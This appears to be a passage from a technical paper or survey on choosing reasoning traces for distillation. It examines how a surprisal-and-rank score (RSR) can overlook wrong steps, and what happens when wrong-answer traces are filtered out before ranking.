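Scores based on the student's probabilities can miss errors that a reward model is supposed to catch. Suppose a trace contains the line 15 × 14 = 200, and the student gives the correct answer, 210, a probability of 0.3 and 200 a probability of 0.2, ranking them first and second. Writing 200 instead of 210 adds 1 to the sum of ranks and 0.4 to the sum of surprisals. In a trace of 9,000 tokens, the average for QwQ, this changes RSR by about 0.00002 if the surrounding tokens keep their scores. Li and colleagues note that familiar wording can preserve an incorrect step.

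About 81% of the traces RSR selected for Qwen2.5-7B passed an answer check, almost exactly the average for the whole pool, which confirms that RSR doesn't favour right answers. *MI-Distillation* (2026) therefore removes wrong answers before applying its own surprisal-based score, on the grounds that they teach invalid reasoning. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) likewise frames the task as choosing among several correct traces, and it scores each part of a trace using only a short stretch of preceding text.

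Yet when Yang and colleagues removed wrong answers before applying RSR, the students' average accuracy fell from 51.3% to 50.7%. The filter removed nearly a fifth of the traces RSR would probably have picked, with no benefit. The wrong traces in Muennighoff and colleagues' s1K did no obvious harm either. This may be true only of hard mathematics, where a long trace with a wrong answer can still contain pages of sound work. None of these studies used a reward model to remove traces with right answers but bad reasoning before ranking the rest by their fit to the student.
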